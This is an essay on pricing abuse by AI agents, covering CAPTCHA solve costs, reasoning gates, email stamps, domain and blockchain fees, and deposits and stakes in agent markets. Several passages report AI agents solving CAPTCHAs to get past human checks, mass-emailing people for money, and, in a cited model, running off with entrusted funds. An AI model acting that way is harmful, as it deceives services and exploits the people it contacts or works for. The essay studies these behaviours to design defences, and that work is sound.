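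Liu and colleagues also argue that the expense would ruin an attacker, but an abuser would choose a cheaper model than the one they cite. That model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored best and cost $3,122 to run. Judging by its scores, it attempted five puzzles of each type and solved eight in all, at about $390 each. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2 percent for a total of $6.50. If it attempted all 519 puzzles in the set, each solution cost around 40 cents, less than the 48 cents needed against the refund scheme. The high failure rate is a better protection than the expense, because a service can block anyone who fails many times in a row.

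An abuser can hire people to solve puzzles that models can't, so better puzzles can raise the price of a solution only back to what those people charge. At 36 cents an hour, 31 seconds of work costs 0.3 cents.

### Recognising agents instead of charging them

Some companies that supply CAPTCHAs have responded by designing harder puzzles, and many collect information about the visitor, such as mouse movements, cookies, the network address and the browser version. The third version of reCAPTCHA shows no puzzle and gives each visitor a risk score. Jin and colleagues observed that Google and others now keep some puzzles mainly to collect data on behaviour, even though software can already solve them.

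In the deterrence condition, a puzzle raises the friction, f, while detection lowers the success rate, p. A detector that blocks 97 percent of the refund schemer's claims cuts the expected gain per claim from 50 cents to 1.5 cents. That is less than the 2 cents the agent spends on writing the claim, so the scheme loses money even without a fee or a puzzle. Cheaper inference barely weakens this defence, but it weakens a great deal when agents behave more like people.

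Song and colleagues measured how much such checks can add. For eight of their puzzle families, they ran a second version that accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags matched the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88 to 24 percent, and the best agent in this version, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45 percent. Their checks are simple rules in a simulated environment, so commercial detectors may do better or worse.

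United Nations University tried an automated solver on its own websites and found that the most effective defence was tracking how often puzzles were solved from one network address. It also recommends device attestation, in which a phone or computer proves it is genuine hardware without revealing its owner. Attestation doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using the device, but it forces an abuser to obtain more devices.

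Detection can also create a cost indirectly. Jin and colleagues found that solving services charged more for workers with good reCAPTCHA scores, and prices at two of the services ranged from $1 to $2.99 per thousand. Good scores had become scarce and abusers had to buy them, although they were still very cheap.

### Charging agents in tokens

Kumar and colleagues accept that agents will get in, and want each entry to use up model tokens. They call the puzzles that do this reasoning gates, and set four criteria for them:

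- Asymmetry: a puzzle must be cheap to create and check but expensive to solve.
- Scalability: the service must be able to produce billions of different puzzles without people writing them.
- Robustness: solvers must not be able to avoid the expense with a web search, a memorised answer, ordinary software or a hired worker, and checking an answer must not expose the server to attack.
- Compatibility: the difficulty must be adjustable, and legitimate agents with small, text-only models must be able to take part.

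Existing problems fail at least one of these requirements. To check a programming exercise, the server would have to run a stranger's code. Experts have to write hard science questions by hand, and ordinary software can solve many logic puzzles.

Kumar and colleagues use word puzzles instead, in which the first letters of the answers to several clues spell a hidden word. One easy example asks for the ancient epic about the siege of Troy (Iliad), the layering of social classes (stratification), the simplest geometric figure (line), the immersive research method of anthropologists (ethnography) and the study of human society (sociology). The hidden word is "isles". Harder puzzles have more clues, cover more subjects and use rarer words.

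The service prepares its puzzles offline. It first collects examples for each level of difficulty by testing puzzles on several models, and counts a puzzle as hard if only the strongest models solve it. A generator model then uses these examples, along with randomly drawn words and subjects, to write new puzzles in bulk. Another model checks that each one has a solution before it goes into the puzzle bank. This check matters because 46% of the puzzles written by GPT-4o were unsolvable, compared with 4% for o3-mini and none for o3.

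When an agent asks for access, the server picks puzzles from the bank and compares each of the agent's answers with the stored one. The agent gets in if it solves the required number of puzzles. Comparing two words takes almost no computing, and the server needs no model at this stage.

In a small user test, the reasoning gates were harder for people than for AI agents, the reverse of a CAPTCHA. Ten people attempted the gates without AI assistance and took about 11 minutes. Six out of ten attempts succeeded with internet access, and two out of ten without it. Agents using a browser succeeded every time, in about two and a half minutes with o3-mini and just under five with o3. Agents connected directly to the service through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools, took 30 seconds with o3-mini and 17 with o3.

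People therefore need another way in, and Kumar and colleagues suggest a login or device attestation. An agent that can pass for a person will use whichever route is easier, so the gate can impose its puzzle only on agents that identify themselves or that the service has already recognised.

### A constant ratio and a falling bill

Kumar and colleagues measure asymmetry by dividing the tokens needed to solve a puzzle by the tokens needed to create it. On the hardest puzzles, o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to create one and DeepSeek R1 used 46,000 to solve one, a ratio they give as 9.2. The ratio averaged 6.4 for reasoning models and 5.2 for models that answer without long reasoning. They count tokens instead of dollars because prices also reflect the sellers' commercial strategies.

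But an abuser pays in dollars. Assume a price of $10 per million output tokens, a round figure for a capable model, and then a tenth and a hundredth of that:

| Price per million tokens | Cost of solving | Cost of creating | Ratio | Refund schemer's profit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.46 | $0.049 | about 9 | $0.02 |
| $1 | $0.046 | $0.0049 | about 9 | $0.43 |
| $0.10 | $0.0046 | $0.00049 | about 9 | $0.48 |

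At the first price, the gate almost stops the refund scheme. At a tenth of that price, the schemer keeps nine tenths of the original profit, even though the ratio has not changed. The ratio shows whether the service can afford to run the gate, since an attacker who requests endless puzzles should not cost the service more than the attacker spends. Deterrence depends on the dollar cost of solving the puzzles. If inference costs fall 13-fold a year, that cost drops to a tenth in about eleven months. If they fall 4.7-fold a year, it takes a year and a half.

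The 46,000 tokens are also close to a worst case. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, reasoning models used about 4,400 tokens on average and got half right. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, got 37 percent right with about 400 tokens per puzzle, or roughly 1,100 tokens per correct answer. At $10 per million tokens, each correct answer costs about 1.1 cents. A service can make quick guessing unprofitable by requiring several correct answers in a row, but then honest agents with weak models will fail more often too.

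As token prices fall, the service could set more puzzles. If they fall tenfold and the agent has to solve ten times as many puzzles, the bill returns to 46 cents and the service pays no more than before. Adding puzzles is easier than making a CAPTCHA harder, because no person has to do the extra work. Honest users' agents would still face the same bill and possibly a much longer wait. Forty-six cents may be acceptable for a refund claim, but hardly for reading a web page. The money also goes to whoever runs the model, and the website gets none of it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the computation uses energy too.

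### Fresh human effort in every time window

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, go back to puzzles for people but require them again and again. A CAPTCHA at registration costs an abuser once, and software can then run the fake account for years. Under their scheme, an account stays active only if someone solves a new challenge in every time window, such as a day. The proposal rests on four assumptions:

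1. Within a deadline of seconds, people usually solve the challenge and machines rarely do.
2. A solution works for only one account and one window.
3. The service rejects late answers, so nobody can build up a stock of solutions.
4. One person can solve at most τ challenges per window, where τ is some fixed number.

An abuser who employs m people can then keep at most m·τ accounts active, so s accounts need at least s/τ people. The labor required grows in proportion to the number of accounts and recurs in every window. This holds even if the abuser hires solvers and relays challenges to them in real time, since each account still takes up somebody's attention.

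The proof does not give the cost per account, which could be very low. A worker who takes 12 seconds per challenge and earns 36 cents an hour costs 0.12 cents per challenge. At one challenge a day, a fake account would cost 44 cents a year, while an honest user would spend 73 minutes a year, worth about $24 at $20 an hour. The service could send every account its challenge at the same moment, so that each worker could answer only one or two before the deadline. But honest users would also have to be at their screens then.

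Maleki and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge on 30 people and a set of vision-language models:

| Challenge | People's success | People's average time | Models' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a distorted image | 92% | 6.2 seconds | 12% |
| Short reasoning tasks | 85% | 11.8 seconds | 18% |
| Responding with speech or movement | 100% | 8.1 seconds | about 0% |
| Following moving targets | 95% | 14.5 seconds | about 0% |

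The first two rows are a problem for the linear result, because its proof assumes machines have a negligible success rate. If a model solves 18 percent of the reasoning challenges in time, someone with 10,000 accounts can keep about 1,800 of them active in any window without employing anybody. The service would have to close accounts that repeatedly miss a window, and some honest users would lose theirs. The zeros may reflect the set-up more than the abilities of AI in general, since the models were used through standard interfaces, without tools for speaking or for tracking a target in real time.

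Maleki and colleagues expect machines to catch up on particular tasks and propose rotating or replacing those tasks. Their result holds only if each window has at least one suitable kind of task. Recent tests suggest that replacements would have to come quickly. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues counted clicking icons in the right order among their hard puzzle types. GPT-5 solved 10 percent of these puzzles, or 25 percent after seeing two solved examples. On a similar puzzle in Song and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56 percent with icons and 97 percent with objects in photographs. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the comparison is rough, but the models are only months apart. Once a model can meet the deadline, keeping a fake account active costs only the inference. The total cost still grows in proportion to the number of accounts, but the cost per account falls with the price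 of running the model.

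## Stamps and fees: charging money for each message, account or submission

Better models make puzzles easier to solve, but they do not reduce a fee, as long as the abuser really has to pay it. If a service charges one cent per message, a person with an old phone and the operator of ten thousand agents both pay one cent for each message they send.

A one-cent stamp becomes a larger share of an abuser's costs as agents get cheaper. If an agent writes a message for $0.02, the stamp makes up a third of the total cost. If writing the message costs $0.0015, the stamp makes up 87 percent. Unlike a solved puzzle, which is of no use to anyone, the cent also goes to someone who can spend it.

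Yet hardly anyone pays to send an email.

### Why email has no stamps

The idea of charging postage for email is nearly as old as email. One contributor to a mailing list on internet history recalled trying to write stamps into the email standards of the 1970s. John Levine replied in *History of the Economics of the Internet?* that e-postage is a superficially appealing bad idea. He has argued against it for more than twenty years, and said little had changed since his 2003 paper except that some of the numbers now needed a few more zeros.

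In a 2004 debate on an anti-spam mailing list, Levine named transaction costs, settlements and identity as the three big problems. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of 25 billion legitimate emails a day that year, a one-cent stamp would have meant collecting $250 million a day in one-cent payments. The payment system would have had to process each stamp for far less than a cent and with very few mistakes. Levine thought that getting the cost down even to $0.0001 per transaction was well beyond the state of the art, because each mistake costs real money.

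Settlement means passing the money on. If the sender buys stamps from one email provider and the recipient uses another, the two providers must keep accounts with each other or agree on someone to do it for them. Identity matters because the system has to charge the right person. Levine (2002), in *e-postage yet again, was anybody else been spammed by "no-ip.com" yet?*, imagined a home computer that catches a virus and sends 50,000 messages by the next day, spending $1,000 of its owner's money. The spammer pays nothing, as with the stolen computers in Laurie and Clayton's second calculation.

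Stolen postage is easier to notice than stolen computing because the owner gets a bill. A prepaid balance of $5 would also stop the virus after 250 messages at two cents each. But in that case the owner is protected by the small balance, and the stamp works mostly as a rate limit.

Per-message fees burden honest senders who run mailing lists. A hiking club that emails a newsletter to 5,000 members every week would pay $2,600 a year in one-cent stamps. Recipients could exempt senders they trust from the fee, as someone suggested to Levine in 2002, but spammers would then try to impersonate those senders.

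The scheme that got furthest, run by the certification firm Goodmail in the 2000s, avoided most of these problems by not charging spammers. Out-Law reported that AOL and Yahoo would let bulk senders pay between $0.0025 and $0.01 per message to be sure of getting past the spam filters, provided they wrote only to people who had opted in. Both companies said they would treat all other email as before, so a spammer who did not join faced no new cost. The digital rights group EFF objected that the fees would quickly add up for noncommercial mailing lists. CircleID's *how bad is goodmail* estimated that a sender would need about $10,000 to get set up. By February 2011 Goodmail was shutting down and its customers were looking for replacements (laura, 2011, *Goodmail alternatives*).

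Researchers at Yahoo also suggested a voluntary one-cent stamp, with the proceeds going to charity. Word to the Wise's *E-Postage Just Won't Die* (2009) reported that Yahoo had no plans to develop it.

Levine also argued in 2004 that no postage scheme in history had existed to deter use rather than to pay for delivery. Someone replied by asking whether free paper mail wouldn't increase the volume of post. It seems right to me that it would, whatever the purpose of postage was, and there is now much better evidence on how abusers respond to a price.

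### What phishers pay for a domain name

Phishing sites imitate banks, delivery firms and other companies to steal passwords and money, and many need their own domain name. Blocklists and domain sellers (registrars) quickly make these names unusable, so phishers keep buying new ones. Prices vary widely between registrars and between endings such as .com and .top, so researchers can check whether phishers prefer cheaper domains.

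In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) compared 14,474 domains registered by phishers with about 15,400 benign ones. They started with 534,000 blocklisted web addresses from August 2023 to January 2024. To exclude legitimate websites that had been hacked, they kept only domains that were less than about three months old when blocklisted and were then suspended. They also collected 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, including prices, discounts, payment methods and identity checks.

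The phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and the benign ones $8.62, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, funded the research. Nearly half of the phishing domains cost $2 or less, but one, usps.bar, had a list price of $69.

Nosyk and colleagues then estimated how the number of phishing domains at each combination of registrar and ending varied with 14 features, holding the others constant. They obtained two separate estimates for money:

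- A price one dollar lower went with 6.6 percent more phishing domains.
- A discount one dollar larger went with 49 percent more.

Summaries often merge the effects of lower prices and discounts. Even the study's own abstract applies the 49 percent figure for discounts to each dollar off "registration fees". The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, by Nosyk, keeps the two apart, and Tajalizadehkhoob's slides on the same study, *INFERMAL*, label the relationship with price as weak. The gap widens because each effect compounds with every dollar. If the pattern held over five dollars, a lower price would go with 38 percent more phishing domains, and a discount with more than seven times as many.

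Discounts may matter more because they usually apply to the first year, and phishers don't need a domain for longer than that. But promotions attract ordinary customers too, and none of the 14 features measures how many domains a registrar sells overall. A promotion that doubled everyone's purchases would double the number of phishing domains without appealing to phishers in particular.

A second model deals with this by estimating whether an individual domain is malicious or benign. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3 percent, and price had no statistically significant effect. This result is more relevant to designing a fee, because a fee should deter abusers more than honest users, and low prices seem to attract both. However, the model gives each registrar and each domain ending its own baseline, which may absorb part of the effect of price.

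Neither model shows what would happen if a registrar raised its prices. ICANN notes that the estimates are correlations and that the features describe what a registrar offers, not necessarily what a particular buyer used. Cheap registrars may also be lax in ways that the 73 features miss. Nosyk and colleagues also suspect that price matters less to phishers who have many stolen credit cards. The cardholder then pays the fee, as the owner of the infected computer does in Levine's example.

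Phishers can also switch sellers. For much of 2007 and 2008, names ending in .cn cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, found that spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately. They used up their stock over the next six weeks and moved to the Russian ending, .ru, where new registrations reached the old .cn level. The total volume of spam did not change. The case cannot show whether the price or the paperwork drove the spammers away, because both changed together, but it does show that one seller can achieve little while another stays cheap.

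Price cuts have attracted abuse as well. Domain Incite reported that after the registrar AliBaba sold .club names for 44 cents, the share of observed .club domains used in spam rose from 17.9 to 35.4 percent. It said the two were probably linked, but warned that other factors could have contributed.

### When Ethereum became cheaper

Blockchains offer a cleaner test, because every transaction carries a fee and anyone can count the transactions. On Ethereum, one of the largest, scammers pay this fee to send the transfers used in a scam called address poisoning. Wallet addresses are long and hard to remember, so people often copy them from their list of past payments. A scammer creates an address with the same first and last characters as one the victim has paid before. The scammer then makes a tiny or worthless transfer that puts this address on the victim's list, hoping the victim will later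 copy it by mistake.

Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade lowered fees on 3 December 2025, about sixfold according to The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026). Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* compares the 90 days before and after the upgrade. Transfers of less than one cent rose from 4.2 million to 29.9 million in USDT and from 2.6 million to 14.9 million in USDC, both tokens worth about a dollar. Transfers of more than one cent stayed relatively stable.

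Coin Metrics' *Ethereum's Post Fusaka Activity Surge* also found this pattern, estimating that tiny transfers in these two tokens grew from 3–5 percent of all Ethereum transactions to 10–15 percent. According to The Defiant's figures, tiny transfers across 101 tokens rose from about 30,000 to 167,000 a day, or 5.6-fold. If fees fell sixfold, the senders spent about the same total on fees and made more attempts.

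Here the fee had been quite good at deterring abusers without deterring honest users. When it fell, poisoning rose sharply and ordinary payments hardly changed. Not every tiny transfer is an attack, and other things may have changed in the same months, but it is hard to think of another reason why only tiny transfers would multiply right after the upgrade.

Comparing two blockchains gives a similar picture. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, counted attacks over two years on Ethereum and on Binance Smart Chain, where fees are much lower. Dividing the losses by the attempts, as Etherscan lists them, gives the average yield of an attempt:

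| | Attempts | Losses | Loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 17.4 million | $79.3 million | $4.57 |
| Binance Smart Chain | 252.7 million | $4.5 million | $0.018 |

The cheaper chain had almost 15 times as many attempts, and each brought in less than two cents on average. Few people would make them if each cost a dollar. The victims on the two chains may also differ in wealth, so the fee may not explain the whole gap.

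Low fees encourage other kinds of waste. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) counted transactions that changed nothing on the ledger except to pay the fee. They made up 2.6 percent of transactions on Ethereum. On Optimism and Base, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, they made up 24 percent and 37 percent. Most of those on the cheaper networks came from trading bots that send transactions in case a profitable price difference turns up. The fee difference is only part of the explanation, because Ethereum also has services that test such trades before submitting them.

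Pahari and colleagues found that most of the speculative arbitrage bots on Optimism and Base lost money once the cost of failed attempts was included, yet their operators kept paying. Under the deterrence condition, people stop when an activity loses money, but they have to notice the loss first, and an automated system can run for a long time before anyone checks.

### Moving to whatever is free

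Fees also change what people submit. In 2008, the European Patent Office introduced higher charges for applications with many claims, the numbered statements that define what an invention covers. According to research that Naito cites, applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, descriptions of inventions have been getting longer for two decades. Examiners may therefore have as much to read as before.

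The applicants were not cheating, and they had to pay skilled people to rewrite the claims. Naito notes that fitting a text to a limit while preserving its scope is now an ordinary task for a language model. A refund schemer charged 48 cents per submission could ask an agent to combine fifty claims in one letter, reducing the fee to about one cent per claim. Address poisoners already do something similar. Coin Metrics describes one Ethereum transaction that sent tiny transfers to 12 recipients.

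The office could charge for every claim, page and cited document. This would make fees harder to avoid, but honest applicants with complicated cases would pay more and would need to understand the price list.

### One stamp for spam, another for scams

Under the deterrence condition, the stamp price needed to stop a particular kind of abuse is the expected gain from a message minus the cost of producing it.

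Laurie and Clayton's sales figures from 2004 imply that mass spammers gained an average of 0.15 cents per email. A stamp at that price would have removed the entire gain. Someone who sent 60 emails a day would have paid nine cents.

Address poisoning succeeds about as rarely but brings in far more. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 56.4 million attempts between November 2022 and May 2025, and 4,209 mistaken payments worth $166 million. About one attempt in 13,400 succeeded, and the average payment was $39,500. The average attempt therefore brought in $2.95, and still $1.71 without the largest payment, which was about $70 million.

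Suppose an agent studies each target of an email scam and writes a personalised message for $0.02, and that one message in a thousand brings in $2,000. The success rate and the gain are illustrative assumptions.

| | Chance of success | Gain from a success | Stamp needed | The same stamp on 60 emails a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spam, 2004 | 3 in 100,000 | $50 | $0.0015 | $0.09 |
| Address poisoning on Ethereum | 1 in 13,400 | $39,500 | $2.95 | $177 |
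| Personalised scam, assumed figures | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $1.98 | $119 |

A stamp priced just high enough to stop mass spam would take less than a thousandth of a personalised scammer's gain. Raising the price enough to stop the scammer would cost an ordinary sender $119 a day. No price in between solves the problem. A ten-cent stamp, for example, would leave the scammer with 95 percent of the profit and cost the ordinary sender $6 a day.

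Some targets are also more profitable than the average. According to Etherscan, poisoners concentrate on addresses that hold large balances or make frequent or large transfers. A $2.95 fee would make an average attempt unprofitable, but scammers could still afford to target the richest wallets.

Cheap agents make this worse by making personalised scams profitable. When a personalised message took an hour of someone's time, worth $20, the scam in the table would have lost $18 per message even without a stamp. If an agent writes the message for $0.02, the scam earns $1.98. If spammers switch from identical advertisements to personalised messages, a stamp priced to deter the old spam will no longer cover the expected gain.

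If only messages to strangers were charged, an honest person who writes to one new contact a day would pay about $2 a day instead of $119. That is still more than $700 a year, and it would be a heavy burden on job seekers and others who have to approach people they don't know. Refunding the fee when the recipient welcomes the message would reduce the cost further, but the stamp would then be a deposit.

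### Agents that have to pay their way

In September 2026, agents from a platform called iLands began emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with offers of paid work. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes offers to check an article's facts for $20, to report on exposed surveillance cameras and to explain what an AI agent is. The agents could spend their earnings on the tokens they need to operate. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received about 40 of these emails in a week, many of them asking for money.

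Running costs did not prevent the flood of emails. If an email costs $0.02 to write, an agent selling a $20 service breaks even with one sale per thousand emails. Few seem to have managed that, since many of the agents wrote that they were not making any money. As with the trading bots, somebody was covering the losses, perhaps out of curiosity or in hope of later income.

A stamp could still reduce volume, because budgets run out even when nobody calculates the expected gain. A budget of $5 pays for 250 emails at $0.02 each, but only 166 with a one-cent stamp and 41 with a ten-cent stamp. But a stamp would not have helped Sebo much if many different agents each wrote to him once or twice. One-cent stamps on all 40 emails would have cost their senders 40 cents in total. The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised, added an unsubscribe option and said the company was looking at rate limits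 and at ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

The administrator of toot.wales, a server on the social network Mastodon, announced a much higher price: AI agents would have to pay $100 to set up an account and $10 per email to the team (jaz, 2026). An agent calling itself Arkady, which had registered before reading the policy, wrote that it could not meet the terms and asked for its account to be deleted. The administrator replied publicly that the agents still owed $110.

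The policy also required agents to name a human owner, so the fee may not have been the only obstacle. More importantly, Arkady had already opened an account and sent an email without paying. The fee worked because the agent read the policy and followed it. An agent set up for fraud probably would not, so the server would have to collect the money before accepting the account.

Some agents have money to spend. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published a message from a self-described autonomous agent that had a wallet with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Schneier thought the message read like AI writing but accepted that a person might be behind it. The agent reported that CAPTCHAs, blocked network addresses and waiting periods for new accounts had stopped it in various places. Payment services such as Stripe and PayPal were no use because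 they would take two days to pay out. With $4.75, the agent could not have afforded the Mastodon fee, but it could have bought 475 one-cent stamps.

Payments between machines could also remove some of the old objections to postage. Coinbase's x402 is a standard for attaching a payment to a web request, and Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl lets websites charge crawlers for access to their pages. If a website charged a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that read 20 pages for its owner would owe two cents, and a scraper that wanted a million pages would owe $1,000. Solving an Anubis puzzle on each of those million pages would cost the scraper about 36 cents in computing.

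This ratio is far better than any computing puzzle achieves, but the website still has to block crawlers that do not pay. If human visitors read for free, scraper operators have a strong incentive to disguise their scrapers as human visitors.

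## Deposits and stakes: money forfeited only after abuse

A stamp costs honest senders and spammers the same amount. A deposit can cost honest senders much less, because they lose it only if a judge finds abuse. The judge may be the recipient, a company or a group of other agents.

### What each side can expect to lose

Let D be the deposit, q the chance that an abuser gets caught and loses it, and e the chance that an honest user loses it by mistake. On average, an abuser loses q·D per attempt, while an honest user loses e·D plus the cost of having the money tied up.

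The refund scheme needs 48 cents of added friction per claim. If the refund desk catches 80 percent of false claims, a deposit of 60 cents is enough, because 0.8 × $0.60 = $0.48. If the desk also wrongly rules against 1 percent of honest customers, honest customers lose an average of 0.6 cents per claim. Tying up 60 cents for a month at 10 percent interest costs them another half a cent.

In general, the deposit must equal the missing friction divided by q. Apart from the tied-up money, an honest user therefore pays e/q times the price of an equally effective stamp. For the refund desk, that is one eightieth. The table compares this case with two others, all with assumed error rates:

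| | q | e | Deposit | Honest user's average cost | Equally effective stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund claims, careful judge | 80% | 1% | $0.60 | $0.011 | $0.48 |
| Personalised scam emails | 50% | 0.1% | $3.96 | $0.005 | $1.98 |
| Refund claims, careless judge | 80% | 70% | $0.60 | $0.43 | $0.48 |

A deposit set to deter the personalised scam costs someone who sends 60 emails a day about 30 cents a day, compared with $119 a day for the stamp. But the sender needs $238 available for deposits, even if each one is returned after a day.

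In the last row, the desk rules against any claim that looks machine-written. This catches most of the schemer's claims. But honest customers now use agents too, and seven in ten of them lose their 60 cents. The deposit is then hardly better than a stamp, and being punished for an honest claim is probably more annoying than paying a fee.

A deposit also limits how much an abuser can do at once. If each refund claim requires a $0.60 deposit, someone with $60 can have only a hundred claims pending, however cheaply an agent writes them.

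### Letting the recipient decide

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a deposit for email called an attention bond. Each recipient sets a price, and the system discards any message from a stranger who has not posted at least that much. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the bond or keeps it. Recipients can exempt people they know by adding them to a list.

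The recipient has to ask every unknown sender for the same bond, but can keep it more often from some than from others. With a $1 bond, an advertiser who loses it nine times in ten pays an average of 90 cents per message, while an old friend who loses it one time in a hundred pays one cent. Loder and colleagues also show that a bond can do better than a perfect filter, because the filter blocks every message the recipient doesn't want, even if the sender would gladly have paid the recipient for the trouble of reading it.

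The drawback is that the recipient who judges a message also keeps the forfeited money. Suppose senders' gains from a message are spread evenly between zero and $1, and the average message leaves the recipient 10 cents worse off, counting the attention it takes. According to the paper's formulas, an average forfeit of 10 cents would maximize everyone's combined benefit, and 90 percent of the messages would still be sent. The recipient does best with an average forfeit of 55 cents, which stops more than half of the messages. A recipient also has reason to take more from senders who have more to gain. A job applicant might therefore lose more than an advertiser, even if the recipient finds the application more useful.

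Loder and colleagues give several reasons why recipients might still return bonds. Returning one shows that the recipient wants to stay in touch, and a reputation for returning them attracts senders who could not otherwise afford the risk. Recipients also compete for senders, and people who write to each other regularly would rather skip the procedure. These reasons don't apply to someone who sets up an attractive address just to collect bonds, and an agent could run thousands of such addresses. Loder and colleagues mention a reviewer's proposed remedy, which is to send forfeited bonds to a charity or the government. Recipients would then no longer profit from keeping a bond, but they also wouldn't be paid for reading.

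Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash also applied for a patent, *Economic solution to the spam problem* (2005), in which a third party holds the money. No large email provider adopted the idea.

### Bonded Sender

A simpler deposit reached the market. *Pre-Approval for Mass E-Mailers on Tap* (Chen, 2002) described a plan by the email company IronPort to have bulk senders post a cash bond with a neutral party. Recipients of unwanted advertising could charge a small amount against the bond. In return, participating email providers let the sender's messages past their filters.

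About 50 companies, including Amazon, had joined IronPort's Bonded Sender program by May 2004, according to *How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, 2004). A company sending five million emails a month paid $2,750 in fees in its first year and posted a $1,000 bond. IronPort deducted $20 from the bond for each complaint above one per million emails and gave the money to a foundation, so it did not profit from ruling against its customers.

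The bond was far too small to deter a spammer. At the 0.15 cents per email that Laurie and Clayton's figures imply, five million spam emails would have brought in $7,500. MediaPost's *Return Path Acquires Whitelist Company* reported that fines were capped at the amount of the bond, however many recipients complained. A spammer who got into the programme could have lost the whole $1,000, paid the fees and still been $3,750 ahead after one month.

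The hardest part for senders was being admitted. Microsoft (2004), which adopted the programme for its email services that May, said senders had to show a history of good conduct and meet stricter standards than the law required. The certification body TRUSTe checked them and monitored complaints, and the programme suspended senders who drew too many. InternetNews' *IronPort Parts With Bonded Sender* reported that the programme reached 250 million inboxes when IronPort handed it to the email firm Return Path.

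*Return Path Drops Bond Requirement* (Gupta, 2006) reported that in April 2006 Return Path dropped the bond, toughened the standards and renamed the programme Sender Score Certified. That fits the arithmetic, since the vetting had probably prevented most of the abuse.

The programme still needed people to report abuse. In 2008, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed in Apache's *Bug 5977* why so much spam was coming from senders on the list. One had registered on the programme's website but could not find a way to report abuse. Another found a reporting channel that was practical only for internet providers. If victims cannot report abuse, q is close to zero, and even a large deposit does little to deter it.

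### Stakes in markets where agents hire agents

Deposits have returned in designs for markets where AI agents buy services from one another. An agent that offers a service posts a stake, a deposit that stays in place over many jobs. If the agent cheats, the market takes part of the stake, a penalty called slashing.

Zhao (2026), in *SYLVA*, works this out for tasks that pass through several agents. The example is an invoice for medical equipment. One agent converts the currency, the next calculates the tariff, another adds a reserve for inventory risk, and the last prepares the payment. If the customer rejects the invoice, the market has to find out whose mistake it was:

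1. The customer has paid the fees into escrow in advance. Each agent signs a receipt that identifies the exact input it received.
2. The system probes 5 to 10 percent of the steps at random, without waiting for a complaint.
3. If the customer rejects the result, at least three other agents repeat the disputed steps from the recorded inputs. An agent that worked correctly with a wrong figure from an earlier step is cleared.
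4. If two thirds or more of them agree on a different output, the accused agent loses part of its stake to the customer's escrow.
5. Once the stake is smaller than one slash, the system switches the agent off.

An agent can also decline a job it does not understand without losing any of its stake.

In Zhao's blockchain version, each slash takes 25 times the fee for a step, and four slashes use up the initial stake. In the simulations, a slash is eight times the fee. If the system probes 5 percent of steps and every probe exposes a fake, an agent that makes up an answer gains at most its fee and loses an average of 1.25 fees per faked step on the blockchain, but only 0.4 in the simulations. With the smaller slash, probing even 10 percent of steps would not deter cheating on its own, so customers have to notice bad results. Zhao's tests are consistent with this. Removing the probes more than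 doubled the time it took to push out unreliable agents in one simulation, although the margins of error overlap. Removing them made little difference in tests with a real language model.

Zhao also measured how often reliable agents were wrongly penalised, which corresponds roughly to e. In a simulated market of 64 agents, the rate was 2 percent, compared with 22 percent when all the agents in a failed chain shared the blame. With a real model, the figures were 2 and 13 percent. When agents could not decline jobs, the 2 percent rose to 9.

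The first market was entirely simulated. The second used 6,543 live calls to a DeepSeek model, but the checks and the customers' verdicts were simulated, and the software that repeated the steps could consult the expected answers. Only the blockchain version relied on a vote among agents. Zhao ran 19 transactions of that version on a test network, and one of them slashed an agent. So the 2 percent does not measure how often agents judging one another would punish the wrong agent.

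Votes among agents could go wrong when rules change. If a regulator raises a tariff overnight and only one agent has updated its figures, three agents using the old tariff can outvote it, and it loses money even though it is right. Agents built on similar models may also make the same mistake.

The customer also has a motive to complain, because the slashed money goes into the customer's escrow. A false complaint costs the customer three step fees for the agents that repeat the work, and brings in 25 if it succeeds. False complaints would be profitable if more than about one in eight succeeded.

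### When there is more to steal than the fee

A stake of a few dozen fees is too small if an agent handles other people's money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can run off with the funds entrusted to it and start again under a new name. Suppose it handles $1,000 for a fee of $50, could take all of it, and would need $50 to restart. Suppose also that tying up a stake for the length of the job costs 1 percent of the stake. With their formula, the stake must be about $909 before honest work pays as well as theft:

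- If it steals, the agent takes $1,000, loses the $909 stake and spends $50 on restarting, which leaves $41.
- If it works honestly, it earns the $50 fee and pays $9 for tying up the stake, which also leaves $41.

This comparison covers a single job and ignores the cost of doing the work. An agent that expects years of further business has more to lose, so a smaller stake may be enough. But even if the judge never makes a mistake, the stake in this example costs the honest agent almost a fifth of its fee, and newcomers without $909 cannot take the job at all. Gatta and colleagues point out that this expense can discourage honest work.

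### Do agents mind losing money?

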